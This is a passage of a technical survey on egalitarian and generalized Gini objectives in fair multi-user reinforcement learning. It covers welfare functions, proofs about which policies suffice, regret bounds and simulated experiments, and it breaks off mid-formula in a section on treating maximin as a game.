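# Egalitarian and Generalized Gini Objectives in Fair Reinforcement Learning

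## The welfare functions and how they enter reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error how to act. Usually each action earns a reward, expressed as a single number, and the program looks for the behaviour with the highest total. Many of the systems that engineers want to control this way serve several parties, such as the roads that meet at a traffic light or the drivers on a ride-hailing platform, and the total can be high even when one party does very badly. Egalitarian and generalized Gini objectives replace the total with a score that gives the most weight to whichever party has the least.

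The standard model, the Markov decision process, consists of states, actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another after each action, and a reward for taking each action in each state. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state; a stochastic policy chooses at random with set probabilities. Following a policy produces rewards r₀, r₁, r₂, …, and the discounted return is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The return varies from run to run because the transitions, and sometimes the policy, are random. Ordinary reinforcement learning maximizes the expected return.

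The fair version of the problem replaces the single reward with a vector that has one entry per user. A user is anyone or anything whose outcome counts separately, such as a person, a road or a computer on a network. In one experiment in *Learning Fair Policies in Multiobjective (Deep) Reinforcement Learning* (Siddique, Weng and Zimmer, 2020), the users are sea otters and the abalone they eat. The return vector lists each user's total discounted reward over time. Researchers call this model a multiobjective Markov decision process and often write "objective" for "user".

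Return vectors have no natural order. One policy may give the northern road a higher return than another policy does, but give the eastern road a lower one, so a program that must choose between the two policies needs a rule for comparing them.

### The trouble with adding rewards

The simplest rule, which economists call utilitarian, adds up the users' rewards. The sum doesn't depend on who gets the reward, so maximizing it may come at one user's expense. On a ride-hailing platform, for example, dispatching to maximize total earnings can repeatedly send the profitable trips to some drivers while others get few. *Fair Policy Optimization in Major-Minor Weakly Coupled Markov Decision Processes* (Tu, Adulyasak and Delage, 2026) sets out to correct this problem.

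Moulin's (2004) textbook chapter *Cardinal Welfarism* gives a starker example. People in a shared fitness room each like exactly one of five radio stations. Maximizing the sum of their enjoyment means playing the most popular station all day, so everyone else hears nothing they like. Maximizing the enjoyment of the worst-off listener means giving each station a fifth of the time, however few fans it has. A compromise named after John Nash maximizes the product of everyone's enjoyment, which gives each station time in proportion to its number of fans.

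Which rule suits a problem depends on what the utilities measure, and no theorem about the rules determines the choice. Moulin does not conclude that the sum is wrong. If the stations were five sinking boats and a rescuer could reach only one, almost anyone would think it right to go to the fullest boat. Equal shares would make sense again if the stations carried news from the listeners' home towns.

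Giving a neglected user a larger weight in the sum ties the weight to a named user, so two users in identical positions are treated differently. Tu and colleagues show that the plain average is the only linear function that does not depend on users' identities and scores a vector of equal entries at their common value. A rule that is both impartial and averse to inequality must therefore be nonlinear, which causes most of the technical difficulty in this field.

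### Maximin, leximin and the generalized Gini function

Let v(1) be the lowest entry of a return vector, v(2) the second lowest, and so on up to v(D), where D is the number of users. Maximin ranks vectors by v(1) alone. Leximin starts in the same way, but if two vectors tie on the lowest entry it goes on to the second lowest, then the third, until it finds a difference. The generalized Gini welfare function, or GGF, is a weighted sum of the ordered entries:

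GGF(v) = w₁·v(1) + w₂·v(2) + … + w_D·v(D), where w₁ > w₂ > … > w_D > 0 and the weights sum to one.

The GGF assigns weights by rank. The largest weight goes to whichever user is worst off under the policy being evaluated, so it can move to a different user when the policy changes. The name comes from the Gini coefficient, a common measure of income inequality. *Multi-objective Bandits* (Busa-Fekete, Szörényi and colleagues, 2017) gives the weights that recover this coefficient. For three users they are 5/9, 3/9 and 1/9, which make the GGF equal to the average utility multiplied by one minus the Gini coefficient.

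Researchers in this line of work require a fair rule to satisfy efficiency, impartiality and equity, which Siddique, Li and Cao (2026) define formally in *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*. Efficiency means that if every user does at least as well under one policy as under another, and someone does better, the better policy must rank higher. Impartiality means that exchanging the users' names changes nothing. Equity is the Pigou–Dalton principle, under which a transfer from a better-off to a worse-off user must count as an improvement if it does not reverse their order. Perny, Weng and colleagues (2013) illustrate the principle with pairs of numbers in *Approximation of Lorenz-Optimal Solutions in Multiobjective Markov Decision Processes*. The vector (10, 10) is better than (14, 6) because a transfer of 4 turns (14, 6) into (10, 10). Combined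 with efficiency, the principle can also rank vectors with different totals. For example, (11, 11) is better than (12, 9) because a transfer of 1 turns (12, 9) into (11, 10), and efficiency then favors raising the second user to 11.

The sum is efficient and impartial but fails equity, because a transfer does not change the total. Maximin is impartial but, as Weng (2019) points out in *Fairness in Reinforcement Learning*, fails both efficiency and equity, because the score does not change when someone above the bottom gains or when a transfer takes place between two users above the bottom. Moulin also allows a weaker version of the transfer principle, which requires only that a transfer never lower the score, and both the sum and maximin satisfy it. Leximin meets all three requirements, as does the GGF with strictly decreasing, positive weights. Tu and colleagues also allow equal and zero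 weights, which makes the average and maximin special cases of the GGF but loses the strict guarantees.

Running totals make it easy to see why the GGF passes. Let L(1) be the lowest utility, L(2) the sum of the two lowest, and so on up to L(D), the sum of them all. The function then becomes

GGF(v) = (w₁ − w₂)·L(1) + (w₂ − w₃)·L(2) + … + w_D·L(D),

and every coefficient is positive. A gain for any user raises at least one running total and lowers none. A Pigou–Dalton transfer does the same. When one vector is at least as high as another on every running total and higher on some, economists say that it Lorenz-dominates the other, and in that case every GGF ranks the pair the same way, whatever its weights.

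The GGF is also the lowest weighted sum obtainable by assigning the D weights to the D users in any order, and later proofs and algorithms rely on this form. If one user has both a higher utility and a larger weight than another, swapping their weights lowers the sum by the difference in weights times the difference in utilities. Repeating such swaps until none is left puts the largest weight on the lowest utility, the next largest on the next lowest, and so on, which is how the GGF assigns them. For the vector (10, 0) and weights of 2/3 and 1/3, the two possible assignments give 6.67 and 3.33, and the GGF is 3.33. Because the GGF is a minimum of linear functions, it is concave and piecewise linear, and it behaves like an ordinary weighted sum as long as the order of the users' utilities doesn't change.

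### An example with three users

Suppose that three policies give three users the return vectors A, B and C:

| Return vector | Sum | Lowest entry | GGF, weights (4, 2, 1)/7 | GGF, weights (100, 10, 1)/111 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A = (1, 10, 10) | 21 | 1 | 4.86 | 1.89 |
| B = (3, 3, 6) | 12 | 3 | 3.43 | 3.03 |
| C = (3, 4, 5) | 12 | 3 | 3.57 | 3.11 |

The sum ranks A first by a wide margin. Maximin ranks A last and ties B and C. Leximin breaks the tie by comparing the second-lowest user, who has 4 under C and 3 under B, so its order is C, B, A. The GGF ranks A first, as the sum does, when its weights are in the ratio 4:2:1, and gives the same order as leximin when they are in the ratio 100:10:1.

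C beats B under both sets of weights and would under any others, because moving one unit in B from the user with 6 to a user with 3 produces C. The running totals for A and C are (1, 11, 21) and (3, 7, 12). Neither dominates, so the ranking depends on the weights. If each weight is r times the next, A ranks higher until r reaches about 3.7. The three fairness properties don't determine whether r should be above or below that value. A policy that is optimal for a GGF is fair by the standard of the chosen weights, so a reader of the experiments needs to know those weights.

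The two columns of GGF scores use two weightings from a wider range. Equal weights give the average, and putting all the weight on the lowest entry gives maximin. If the ratio of each weight to the next grows without limit, the ranking approaches leximin. The weights also approach (1, 0, 0), so the scores of B and C both approach 3, as under maximin, but C scores slightly higher at every finite ratio. No fixed weights reproduce leximin exactly. With 100:10:1, the vector (2.9, 10, 10) scores 3.60 and beats C, although its worst-off user has less than C's. Moulin notes that no welfare function of any kind represents the leximin order exactly.

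It is not obvious that a designer should want to go all the way to leximin. Leximin ranks (1, 1, …, 1) above (0, 100, …, 100), a preference Weng calls debatable. But leximin needs much less information. Moulin reports that it is the only ordering that respects the transfer principle and depends only on how utilities rank against each other. Squaring every entry in the table leaves the leximin order at C, B, A, but the GGF with weights 100:10:1 then ranks A first, with 10.8 against 9.8 for C. Designers usually make up the rewards in reinforcement learning, so the shape of the reward scale can matter as much as the GGF weights.

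### Where the average over chance goes

A policy may produce a different return vector on each run, so a designer has to decide whether to average before or after applying the welfare function. Welfare of expected returns averages each user's return over many runs and then applies the function. Expected welfare applies the function to each run and then averages the scores. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021) calls these *scalarised expected returns* and *expected scalarised returns*, respectively, and reports that multi-objective reinforcement learning mostly uses the first and game theory mostly uses the second.

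Suppose a policy gives two users returns of (10, 0) or (0, 10) with equal probability, and welfare is measured by a GGF with weights of 2/3 and 1/3. The expected returns are (5, 5), so the welfare of expected returns is 5. But every run has a welfare of 3.33, so the expected welfare is also 3.33. A policy that always yields (4, 4) scores 4 on both measures, which makes it worse by welfare of expected returns but better by expected welfare. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) contains a more extreme example, in which one policy has the higher expected return on both objectives but scores zero in every episode.

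Expected welfare equals the welfare of expected returns when the welfare function is linear. With a concave function such as the GGF, expected welfare can be lower than the welfare of expected returns but never higher. Any gap comes from inequality within single runs that evens out when returns are averaged across many runs.

Mertens, Alegre and colleagues (2026), in *It's a matter of timescale*, tie the choice to how the policy will be used. A company that processes large numbers of videos every day cares about average power consumption and average speed. A patient goes through a treatment once, so a good average over hypothetical repetitions doesn't help them if it goes badly. They also describe a third option, which scores the reward vector at every time step. This suits immediate harms, but it would make a traffic light that lets each road through in turn look unfair at every step.

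Siddique, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning* that optimizing expected welfare "cannot theoretically ensure fairness" because the welfare function is non-linear. By contrast, Mertens and colleagues include fairness among the preferences that call for scoring complete individual outcomes, as expected welfare does. Non-linearity explains why expected welfare differs from the welfare of expected returns, but not which to prefer. How often the same users encounter the policy seems a better guide. If the same two users encounter the coin-tossing policy every day, their returns average out to (5, 5), but if they encounter it only once, one of them gets nothing.

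In 2020, Siddique, Weng and Zimmer applied the welfare function to expected returns, so randomizing between policies can increase fairness. Two fixed policies that yield (10, 0) and (0, 10) score 3.33 each, while a coin toss between them has expected returns of (5, 5) and scores 5.

### From income inequality to reinforcement learning

Weymark (1981) introduced the index in *Generalized gini inequality indices*. Work on sequential decisions began with planning, where the transition probabilities and rewards are already known. Ogryczak, Perny and Weng (2013), in *A Compromise Programming Approach to Multiobjective Markov Decision Processes*, used linear programming and a related ordered average to find a single well-balanced policy. Perny and colleagues approximated the whole set of policies that no other policy Lorenz-dominates. The variables in their linear programs form an occupancy measure,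 which records how often, with discounting, a policy visits each state and takes each action there. In 2017, Busa-Fekete and colleagues applied the index to learning in bandit problems, where a learner repeatedly picks among options with unknown payoffs and there are no states to move between. They worked with costs, so lower scores are better and the largest weight falls on the highest cost. Weng proposed fair welfare functions for reinforcement learning in 2019 and included a small traffic-light test. A year later, Siddique, Weng and Zimmer presented theorems and three adapted deep-learning algorithms at the International Conference on Machine Learning.

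## What has been proved about fair objectives when decisions are made over time

The policies described so far choose an action from the current state alone. A policy could also use a record of what each user has already received to favor those who have received less. Whether this makes the outcome fairer depends on whether the designer averages over random outcomes before or after applying the welfare function.

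### Which policies are enough

Siddique and colleagues proved in 2020 that when the objective is the welfare of expected returns, some stationary stochastic policy does as well as any policy that depends on the history. A stationary stochastic policy uses the same action probabilities every time the controller reaches a given state.

The proof uses a policy's occupancy measure x(s, a), which is the expected discounted number of times the policy takes action a in state s. User i's expected return is the sum of x(s, a)·rᵢ(s, a) over all states and actions, so two policies with the same occupancy measure give every user the same expected return. Any history-dependent policy has a stationary counterpart that picks action a in state s with probability x(s, a) divided by the sum of x(s, b) over all actions b. The two policies have the same occupancy measure, so they tie under the GGF, maximin,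 leximin and any other rule that depends only on expected returns.

The stationary policy may have to randomize, for the same reason that a coin toss between (10, 0) and (0, 10) beat either policy alone. In ordinary reinforcement learning, though, some deterministic policy is always optimal. Suppose a single state offers three actions, with rewards (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1). Under GGF weights of 2/3 and 1/3, each action scores 1 per step on its own, but choosing between the first two actions by coin toss scores 1.5.

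Busa-Fekete and colleagues made the same observation about bandit problems and showed that a learner can find the best mixture by trial and error. After T rounds, the learner's regret, the amount by which the generalized Gini index of its average cost exceeds that of the best mixture, is of order 1/√T, ignoring logarithmic factors. No algorithm can improve on this rate by more than a logarithmic factor. They also warn against passing the index of each round's costs to an ordinary bandit algorithm, which would then optimize the average of the indices rather than the index of the average cost.

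A controller that cannot randomize can do almost as well by alternating. With a discount factor of 0.99, strict alternation between (3, 0) and (0, 3) gives the users returns of about 150.8 and 149.2, compared with 150 each from the coin toss. Alternating requires the controller to remember its last action, so memory can help deterministic policies even when the objective is the welfare of expected returns.

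### Why the best choice can change partway through

With a single reward signal, the reward already collected is a constant, so a plan that maximizes future reward also maximizes the total. The rest of an optimal plan is therefore itself optimal from the state it has reached, which is Bellman's principle. Dynamic programming uses this principle to work backwards, storing one best value for each state.

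The GGF breaks this separation because the score of a sum of rewards generally differs from the sum of their scores. In an example from *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, by Siddique and colleagues, two users have accumulated rewards of (10, 0), the weights are 0.8 and 0.2, and the controller must choose between final rewards of (0, 10) and (5, 5). If past rewards count, the totals are (10, 10) and (15, 5), which score 10 and 7. If only future rewards count, the scores are 2 and 5, so the order reverses. A controller that planned the whole episode at the start would plan to choose (0, 10), but if it replanned at this state, counting only future rewards, it would switch to (5, 5).

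Decision theorists call this dynamic inconsistency. Each state no longer has a single best value, so ordinary dynamic programming can return the wrong policy. Linear programming over occupancy measures still works because it optimizes the whole policy at once for a given starting distribution.

### Long-run averages

The 2020 paper also covers the average reward per step over an unlimited future. Siddique and colleagues proved that the optimal score under this measure doesn't depend on the starting state, as long as the controller can travel between all the states it might keep visiting. If one starting state gave a better score than another, a controller at the worse one could travel to where the better policy operates and then follow that policy. The journey would not affect the long-run average.

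Most learning algorithms use discounted rewards, so the paper also bounds what a designer loses by optimizing the discounted GGF when the average is what matters. The loss is at most

R̄(1 − γ)(ρ₁ + ρ₂), where ρ = σ / (γ − (1 − γ)σ).

R̄ is the largest size of the rewards, and σ roughly measures how long a policy takes to settle into its long-run behavior. ρ₁ and ρ₂ are the formula's values for the average-optimal policy and the discounted-optimal policy. If σ is 10 for both policies, the bound is about 0.22R̄ at γ = 0.99 and 0.02R̄ at γ = 0.999. The bound approaches 0 as γ approaches 1 if σ stays bounded.

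That proviso can fail because the discounted-optimal policy changes with γ. Suppose a controller moves between two rooms. Each step it stays in room A earns user 1 a reward of 1, each step it stays in room B earns user 2 a reward of 1, and moving earns nothing. Starting in A, with weights of 2/3 and 1/3 and γ above 1/2, the best discounted policy leaves A with probability 1 − γ at each step and never returns. The two users' expected discounted returns are equal, but in the long run user 2 gets all the reward, and the average rewards of (0, 1) score 1/3. A policy that keeps moving back and forth, but very rarely, scores almost 1/2. The gap of 1/6 remains however close γ is to 1. No stationary policy reaches 1/2 exactly, so here the average-reward result holds only in the limit. The example doesn't contradict the theorem, which requires γ to exceed σ/(σ + 1), a condition this policy never meets,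 but it shows that a discount factor near 1 does not by itself guarantee long-run fairness.

### Whether fairness needs memory

Two papers from 2026 seem to conflict with the 2020 result on stationary policies. *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies* argues that history-dependent policies are fairer than stationary ones. *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning* argues that the best policy generally has to depend on past rewards.

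A small example shows how the two readings of the objective differ. Suppose a run reaches a certain state with accrued rewards of (10, 0) half the time and (0, 10) the other half. The controller can then add (0, 10), (10, 0) or (5, 5), and the weights are again 0.8 and 0.2.

| Choice in the state | Final returns | Expected welfare | Welfare of expected returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay whoever has nothing (needs memory) | (10, 10) | 10 | 10 |
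| Always (5, 5) | (15, 5) or (5, 15) | 7 | 10 |
| Coin toss between (10, 0) and (0, 10) | (10, 10), (20, 0) or (0, 20) | 7 | 10 |
| Always (0, 10) | (10, 10) or (0, 20) | 7 | 7 |

The highest expected welfare is 7 without memory and 10 with it. Memory does not improve the welfare of expected returns, which already reaches its maximum of 10 at (5, 5).

In *Inference-Time Policy Alignment*, Siddique and colleagues state their objective as the welfare of expected returns, but they prove a result about expected welfare. They add each user's running total to the state and, at each step, reward the controller with the increase in the GGF of those totals. Over a run, these increases add up to the GGF of the final totals minus its starting value. Averaging over runs gives the expected GGF, which they wrongly equate in the theorem with the GGF of the expected returns. The construction does show that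 adding running totals to the state provides enough information to maximize expected welfare, but the same paper rejects that objective as unable to ensure fairness.

The proposition in the other 2026 paper by Siddique and colleagues does concern welfare of expected returns. But it shows only that some history-dependent policy does at least as well as every stationary one, which is true because history-dependent policies include stationary ones. The proof appears to give memory an advantage because it assumes that a stationary policy maximizes the GGF of future rewards alone, which the best stationary policy need not do. In the paper's example, where the state always follows (10, 0), the rule "choose (0, 10) here" needs no memory and scores the full 10.

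The 2020 result therefore still holds. Maximizing expected welfare requires memory, and memory can also help a controller limited to deterministic policies or a learning algorithm that would otherwise use only future rewards. But if each of four users can have 100 different running totals, recording them multiplies the number of states by up to 100 million.

### Nash welfare and the question of scale

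These results take the welfare function as given. Mandal and Gan (2023), in *Socially Fair Reinforcement Learning*, ask which function a designer should choose, and answer with four axioms. Two of these, Pareto optimality and anonymity, are the efficiency and impartiality requirements under other names. Continuity requires that if one policy ranks between two others, some mixture of the other two policies' occupancy measures has the same score as the first. The remaining axiom requires the ranking of two policies to depend only on the ratio of each user's returns under them, so multiplying all of one user's rewards by a positive constant can't change the ranking.

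Maximin fails Pareto optimality and the ratio axiom, and the GGF fails the ratio axiom whatever its weights. Mandal and Gan prove that only Nash welfare, the product of the users' returns, satisfies all four axioms, up to transformations that preserve its ranking and provided that each state offers at least four actions. The result depends mainly on the ratio axiom. If doubling one user's return while halving another's counted as an improvement, then by anonymity the reverse would too, yet making both changes restores the starting point. Doubling one return and halving another must therefore leave welfare unchanged, as it does in a product. Returns must also be positive, since (0, 1) and (0, 2) both have a product of zero even though the second is more efficient.

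Suppose that two policies give returns of (20, 12) and (17, 14), and that someone then doubles the scale on which user 2's rewards are recorded:

| Rule | Original scale: (20, 12) against (17, 14) | User 2 doubled: (20, 24) against (17, 28) |
|---|---|---|
| Maximin | 12 < 14 | 20 > 17 |
| GGF, weights (2/3, 1/3) | 14.67 < 15 | 21.33 > 20.67 |
| Nash welfare | 240 > 238 | 480 > 476 |

Maximin and the GGF change their ranking of the two policies, and Nash welfare does not. Whether that counts against them depends on whether the users' returns share a scale, because both rules depend on which user is worse off. Waiting times in seconds on four roads do share a scale, and a rule that ignored it would discard relevant information. When returns have no common scale, the designer has to construct one. For example, in the 2020 conservation experiment, Siddique and colleagues used separate functions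 to convert the number of sea otters and the density of abalone into comparable rewards. Nash welfare does not need a common scale, but it depends on where zero lies. Adding 100 to user 1's return under both policies gives products of 1,440 and 1,638, which reverses its original ranking.

Mandal and Gan show that with n users, the policy that maximizes Nash welfare gives each user at least 1/n of what they would get under the maximin-optimal policy, and that no better general guarantee is possible.

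Nash welfare also looks much harder to learn. Mandal and Gan study a learner that knows the rewards but not the transition probabilities, and measure its total regret over T episodes of H steps each, with S states, A actions and rewards between 0 and 1. Ignoring logarithmic factors, their algorithm's regret is at most of order H²S√(AT) for both maximin and the GGF, regardless of the number of users, n. For Nash welfare the bound is nHⁿ⁺¹S√(AT). They also prove that, for Nash welfare, any learner has regret of at least order n(H/2)ⁿ√(SAT) in some environment, so exponential growth in n is unavoidable.

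Much of this growth comes from the units. Each return can be as large as H, so the product can be as large as Hⁿ, while the other two scores never exceed H. Dividing each upper bound by the largest possible score leaves nHS√(AT) for Nash welfare and HS√(AT) for the others, which differ only by a factor of n. The planning step in Mandal and Gan's algorithm takes polynomial time for maximin and Nash welfare, but time of order n^O(n) for the GGF, because their formulation includes a constraint for every ordering of the users. When the model is known, Busa-Fekete and colleagues use a formulation in which the number of constraints grows only with the square of the number of users.

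### Computing and approximating leximin

Regret is a difference between scores, and no score represents leximin exactly, so these bounds don't extend to it directly. But if the model is finite and known, a designer can compute a leximin-optimal policy exactly. Perny and colleagues describe the linear constraints that characterize occupancy measures, and every solution of those constraints corresponds to a randomized policy. The computation repeats three steps:

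1. Maximize the lowest expected return among the users whose returns are not yet fixed.
2. For each of those users, check whether their return can rise above this level without pushing anyone else below the level already secured for them.
3. Fix the return of every user for whom it can't, and repeat with the rest.

Each round fixes the value of at least one user. If every remaining user's value could be raised separately, averaging the corresponding occupancy measures would raise them all at once, and the level found in step 1 would not have been the maximum. With D users, the procedure therefore ends after at most D rounds. By the result on stationary policies, the resulting policy needs no memory. The averaging argument requires randomization, so the procedure does not carry over to deterministic policies.

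For example, suppose that three actions in a single state give three users rewards of (2, 0, 0), (0, 2, 0) and (0, 2, 3). No mixture gives everyone more than 1 per step. Any mixture that gives everyone at least 1 is optimal under maximin, including one that yields (1, 1, 1). Leximin keeps users 1 and 2 at 1 and raises user 3 as far as possible, so it selects an equal mixture of the first and third actions, which yields (1, 1, 1.5).

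Leximin is much harder to apply when the returns are estimates. It ranks (5.01, 5.01) above (5.00, 100), because a gain of 0.01 for the worst-off user outweighs any loss to better-off users. If the first policy's true returns are (5.00, 5.00), an error of 0.01 has led to a choice that leaves the second user 95 worse off. The GGF is the lowest weighted average of the returns that can be obtained by reordering its weights. If every estimated return is within e of its true value, each of these averages is too, and so is the GGF. The policy with the highest estimated GGF therefore has a true GGF at most 2e below the optimum. The same bound holds for maximin, so the instability comes from leximin's tie-breaking.

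One could treat returns within some tolerance of each other as tied, but pairwise comparisons can then form a cycle. With a tolerance of 0.01, (5.000, 8) beats (5.008, 7), which beats (5.016, 6), which beats (5.000, 8).

The alternative is a GGF with steep weights. Suppose that all utilities lie within a range of width M and that any two different utilities differ by at least d. At the first position where two sorted vectors differ, the better one gains at least d, and it can lose at most M at each later position. The GGF therefore agrees with leximin if each weight is more than M/d times the sum of all the later weights. With M/d = 100 and four users, this condition requires weights at least as steep as 1,020,100 : 10,100 : 100 : 1, so the smallest is about a millionth of the total. With 16 users it would be around 10⁻³⁰ of the total, far too small to influence learning from noisy data.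 Stochastic policies can also produce returns that differ by arbitrarily small amounts, and then no such d exists.

A designer may need the weights only to select the best policy, though, which is easier than reproducing the whole ranking. In the example with three actions, weights in the ratio 4:2:1 are enough to select (1, 1, 1.5). Sufficiently steep weights select a leximin-optimal policy in any known finite model, but how steep they must be depends on the model.

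Research on learning lexicographic objectives mostly assumes that the designer ranks the objectives in a fixed order in advance. When the objectives belong to different users, such a ranking violates impartiality, which leximin respects. Tercan and Prabhu (2024), in *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, report that earlier methods for fixed rankings were heuristics without guarantees, because the Bellman equation does not apply, and propose a policy-optimization method instead. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Stochastic Shortest Path with Mixed Max-Sum Costs* (2025) optimizes one objective at a time, keeping only the actions within a tolerance of the best before optimizing the next. Its algorithm also adds the largest cost so far to the state, much as adding running totals makes expected welfare tractable.

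In *Provable Pluralistic Alignment*, Zhong, Gao and colleagues (2024) come closer to an egalitarian guarantee for learning. They study how to choose one policy using comparisons made by several parties with conflicting preferences. If half the raters rank three options A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A, the pooled comparisons are tied, so a single reward model can't identify B as the compromise. Zhong and colleagues therefore estimate a separate reward function for each party and choose a policy that does well even under pessimistic estimates. They bound the policy's shortfall in utilitarian, Nash and egalitarian welfare, but they do not list leximin among their objectives.

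The bounds assume that the data record which party made each comparison, that the parties' reward functions are linear and share a simple structure, that nobody answers strategically, and that the existing data cover the relevant choices well enough. They also use a comparison model in which the probability of preferring one option depends only on the difference between the two rewards. Adding a constant to all of one party's rewards would therefore leave the data unchanged but could change which party counts as worst off, so the comparisons alone cannot determine whom an egalitarian rule should favor.

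## Experiments with one controller serving several users

Linear programming over occupancy measures needs a known model with a manageable number of states. When a problem has neither, researchers use deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns from experience to estimate returns or choose actions.

In 2019, Weng ran a small pilot in which the controller operated the traffic lights at one simulated eight-lane intersection, with each lane counted as a user. A standard deep Q-network (DQN) minimized the average wait over all lanes, and an adapted version used the GGF. Over 20 runs, the average wait was 420.72 simulator time steps with the standard version and 427.05 with the adapted one, about 1.5% longer. The adapted version made waits much more equal across lanes, though Weng shows this only in a chart. The later experiments also used simulations rather than real roads,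 buildings or networks.

### How the 2020 algorithms work

In 2020, Siddique and colleagues adapted three standard algorithms. The first, DQN, estimates the total discounted reward that will follow each action in a given state. Their version, GGF-DQN, estimates a separate total for each user, so Q(s, a) is a vector. It learns from recorded steps, each consisting of a state s, an action a, a reward vector r and the next state s′:

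1. For every action a′ available in s′, compute r + γQ(s′, a′).
2. Find the action a* for which this vector has the highest GGF.
3. Move the estimate Q(s, a) towards r + γQ(s′, a*).

Step 2 applies the GGF to one possible next state at a time, before any averaging over chance. Siddique and colleagues therefore describe GGF-DQN as optimizing expected welfare, which is a lower bound on their intended objective, the welfare of expected returns. GGF-DQN doesn't optimize expected welfare exactly, because step 2 leaves out what the users received earlier in the run. Its policy is also deterministic, so it can't gain from randomizing.

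The other two algorithms, GGF-PPO and GGF-A2C, adapt policy-gradient methods, which estimate the gradient of the return with respect to the policy network's parameters and adjust the parameters to raise the return. The fair versions compute a separate gradient for each user. A second network estimates each user's expected return from the start of an episode, and the algorithm ranks the users by these estimates. It multiplies the gradient of the user with the lowest estimate by the largest GGF weight, the next user's by the second largest, and so on, then updates the policy using the sum. This procedure directly optimizes the welfare of expected returns and can learn a stochastic policy.

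In the main tests, each weight was half the one before, which is far from leximin. With four users, the weights are 8/15, 4/15, 2/15 and 1/15, so a gain of 8/7 for each of the other three users offsets a loss of 1 for the worst-off user. With 16 users, a gain of barely more than 1 for each of the others is enough.

### Species, roads and data-centre hosts

The species test simulates ten years in 3,650 steps. At each step the controller can do nothing, introduce sea otters, reduce their numbers, protect abalone from poachers, or divide its effort between the last two. Over 50 runs, all three GGF algorithms had higher GGF scores, lower coefficients of variation and higher minimum densities than the standard versions, but lower average densities. Siddique and colleagues found the same pattern when they made the first weight ten times the second.

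In the traffic test, the users were the four directions from which cars reach an intersection. Over 50 runs, each GGF algorithm again had a higher GGF score and a lower coefficient of variation than its standard version, but the average wait was somewhat longer. GGF-PPO scored highest. GGF-DQN had done well with two species but did worse than the policy-gradient methods here, perhaps because it can't randomize. Raising γ from 0.99 to 0.99999 made little difference to GGF-PPO, which suggests that discounting did not reduce long-run fairness much in this task.

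In the third test, a controller divided bandwidth among 16 users, which were hosts on an emulated data-centre network. Each host's reward rose with its bandwidth and fell as queues lengthened. Over 20 runs, GGF-PPO and GGF-A2C had higher GGF scores and lower coefficients of variation than PPO and A2C, but less bandwidth on average.

The higher GGF scores are weak evidence of success, because the fair algorithms were trained to maximize the GGF while their rivals were trained to maximize the average. The coefficient of variation and the minimum are more informative, since no algorithm was trained to optimize either. But Siddique and colleagues plot these results without giving numbers, so it is hard to tell how much the worst-off user gained. They also average the return vectors over test runs before computing the GGF, so a policy that neglected a different user on each run could still score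 well. For the 16 hosts, they report only the minimum, the maximum and the coefficient of variation, which don't show how the second-worst host fared. A leximin comparison requires that information.

### Finding the weights for maximin

A policy-gradient method could pursue maximin by giving all the weight to whichever user is currently last, but the weight then jumps from user to user. Park, Byeon and colleagues (2024), in *The Max-Min Formulation of Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, instead learn a set of weights. The lowest return in a vector is also the smallest weighted average of its entries, because the smallest average puts all the weight on the lowest entry. If Jₖ(π) is user k's expected return under policy π, and the weights wₖ are non-negative and sum to one, then

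max over π of min over w of Σ wₖJₖ(π) = min over w of max over π of Σ wₖJₖ(π).

The left side is the maximin problem, and it equals the right side by linear programming duality applied to occupancy measures. The right side is easier to work with because, for any fixed weights, finding the best policy is ordinary reinforcement learning with a single reward. The best achievable weighted return is also a convex function of the weights, so a learner can minimize it by descent without getting stuck at a suboptimal local minimum.

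The minimizing weights give the maximin value but may not determine the policy. In the earlier one-state example, with rewards of (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1), the minimizing weights are 1/2 each. The first two actions then tie, and a learner that always takes the first leaves user 2 with nothing. Park and colleagues therefore add an entropy term, a bonus for randomizing, which makes the action probabilities vary smoothly with the weights. A small change in the weights can then produce the required mixture. In the example, a controller with a bonus coefficient of 0.1 takes each of the first two actions 49.8% of the time, and the policy approaches an even split between them as the coefficient shrinks.

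The algorithm alternates between training the network and updating the weights. To find which change in the weights would lower the value, it copies the network about 20 times, trains each copy briefly on slightly different weights, and fits a linear function to the resulting values.

Park and colleagues compared it with a utilitarian DQN and a maximin version of GGF-DQN, using five random seeds. In the Four-Room task, a controller collects items in a maze, one of the first type and three of the second, and each type counts as a user. In the traffic task, more cars arrive from the north and south than from the east and west.

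| Method | Four-Room, type 1 (at most 1) | Four-Room, type 2 (at most 3) | Traffic, worst direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Park and colleagues (2024) | 0.96 | 2.88 | −1455 |
| Utilitarian DQN | 0.76 | 2.56 | −2397 |
| Maximin DQN | 0.64 | 0.60 | −1837 |

Park and colleagues attribute the maximin DQN's poor result in Four-Room to slow learning. Its two estimates start at zero, and finding one type of item leaves the lower one at zero. The learner can't identify a useful action until it has found both types, which rarely happens early in training.

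Four-Room reveals little about fairness, however, because collecting all four items is best for both users and therefore maximizes the sum, maximin and every GGF. The utilitarian learner fell short because it learned the task imperfectly, not because it added the rewards. Maximin also doesn't explain the new method's 2.88, since returns of (1, 1) and (1, 3) have the same maximin value.

The traffic task does involve a conflict. The algorithm learned weights of 0.43 for the north, 0.30 for the south, 0.15 for the east and 0.12 for the west, whereas the utilitarian learner in effect weights each direction at 0.25. The algorithm's returns for the four directions had a standard deviation of 174.8, compared with 937.2 for the utilitarian learner. Because the returns were so nearly equal, maximin and leximin differ little here.

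### Maximin as a game

Training 20 copies of a network is expensive. Byeon, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning with Max-Min Criterion*, avoid this by treating the problem as a two-player zero-sum game. A learner chooses the policy to maximize the weighted return, while an adversary chooses the weights to minimize it. After each policy update their first algorithm, ERAM, makes user k's new weight proportional to

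wₖ^β · exp(−(1 − β)Vₖ/τ_w),

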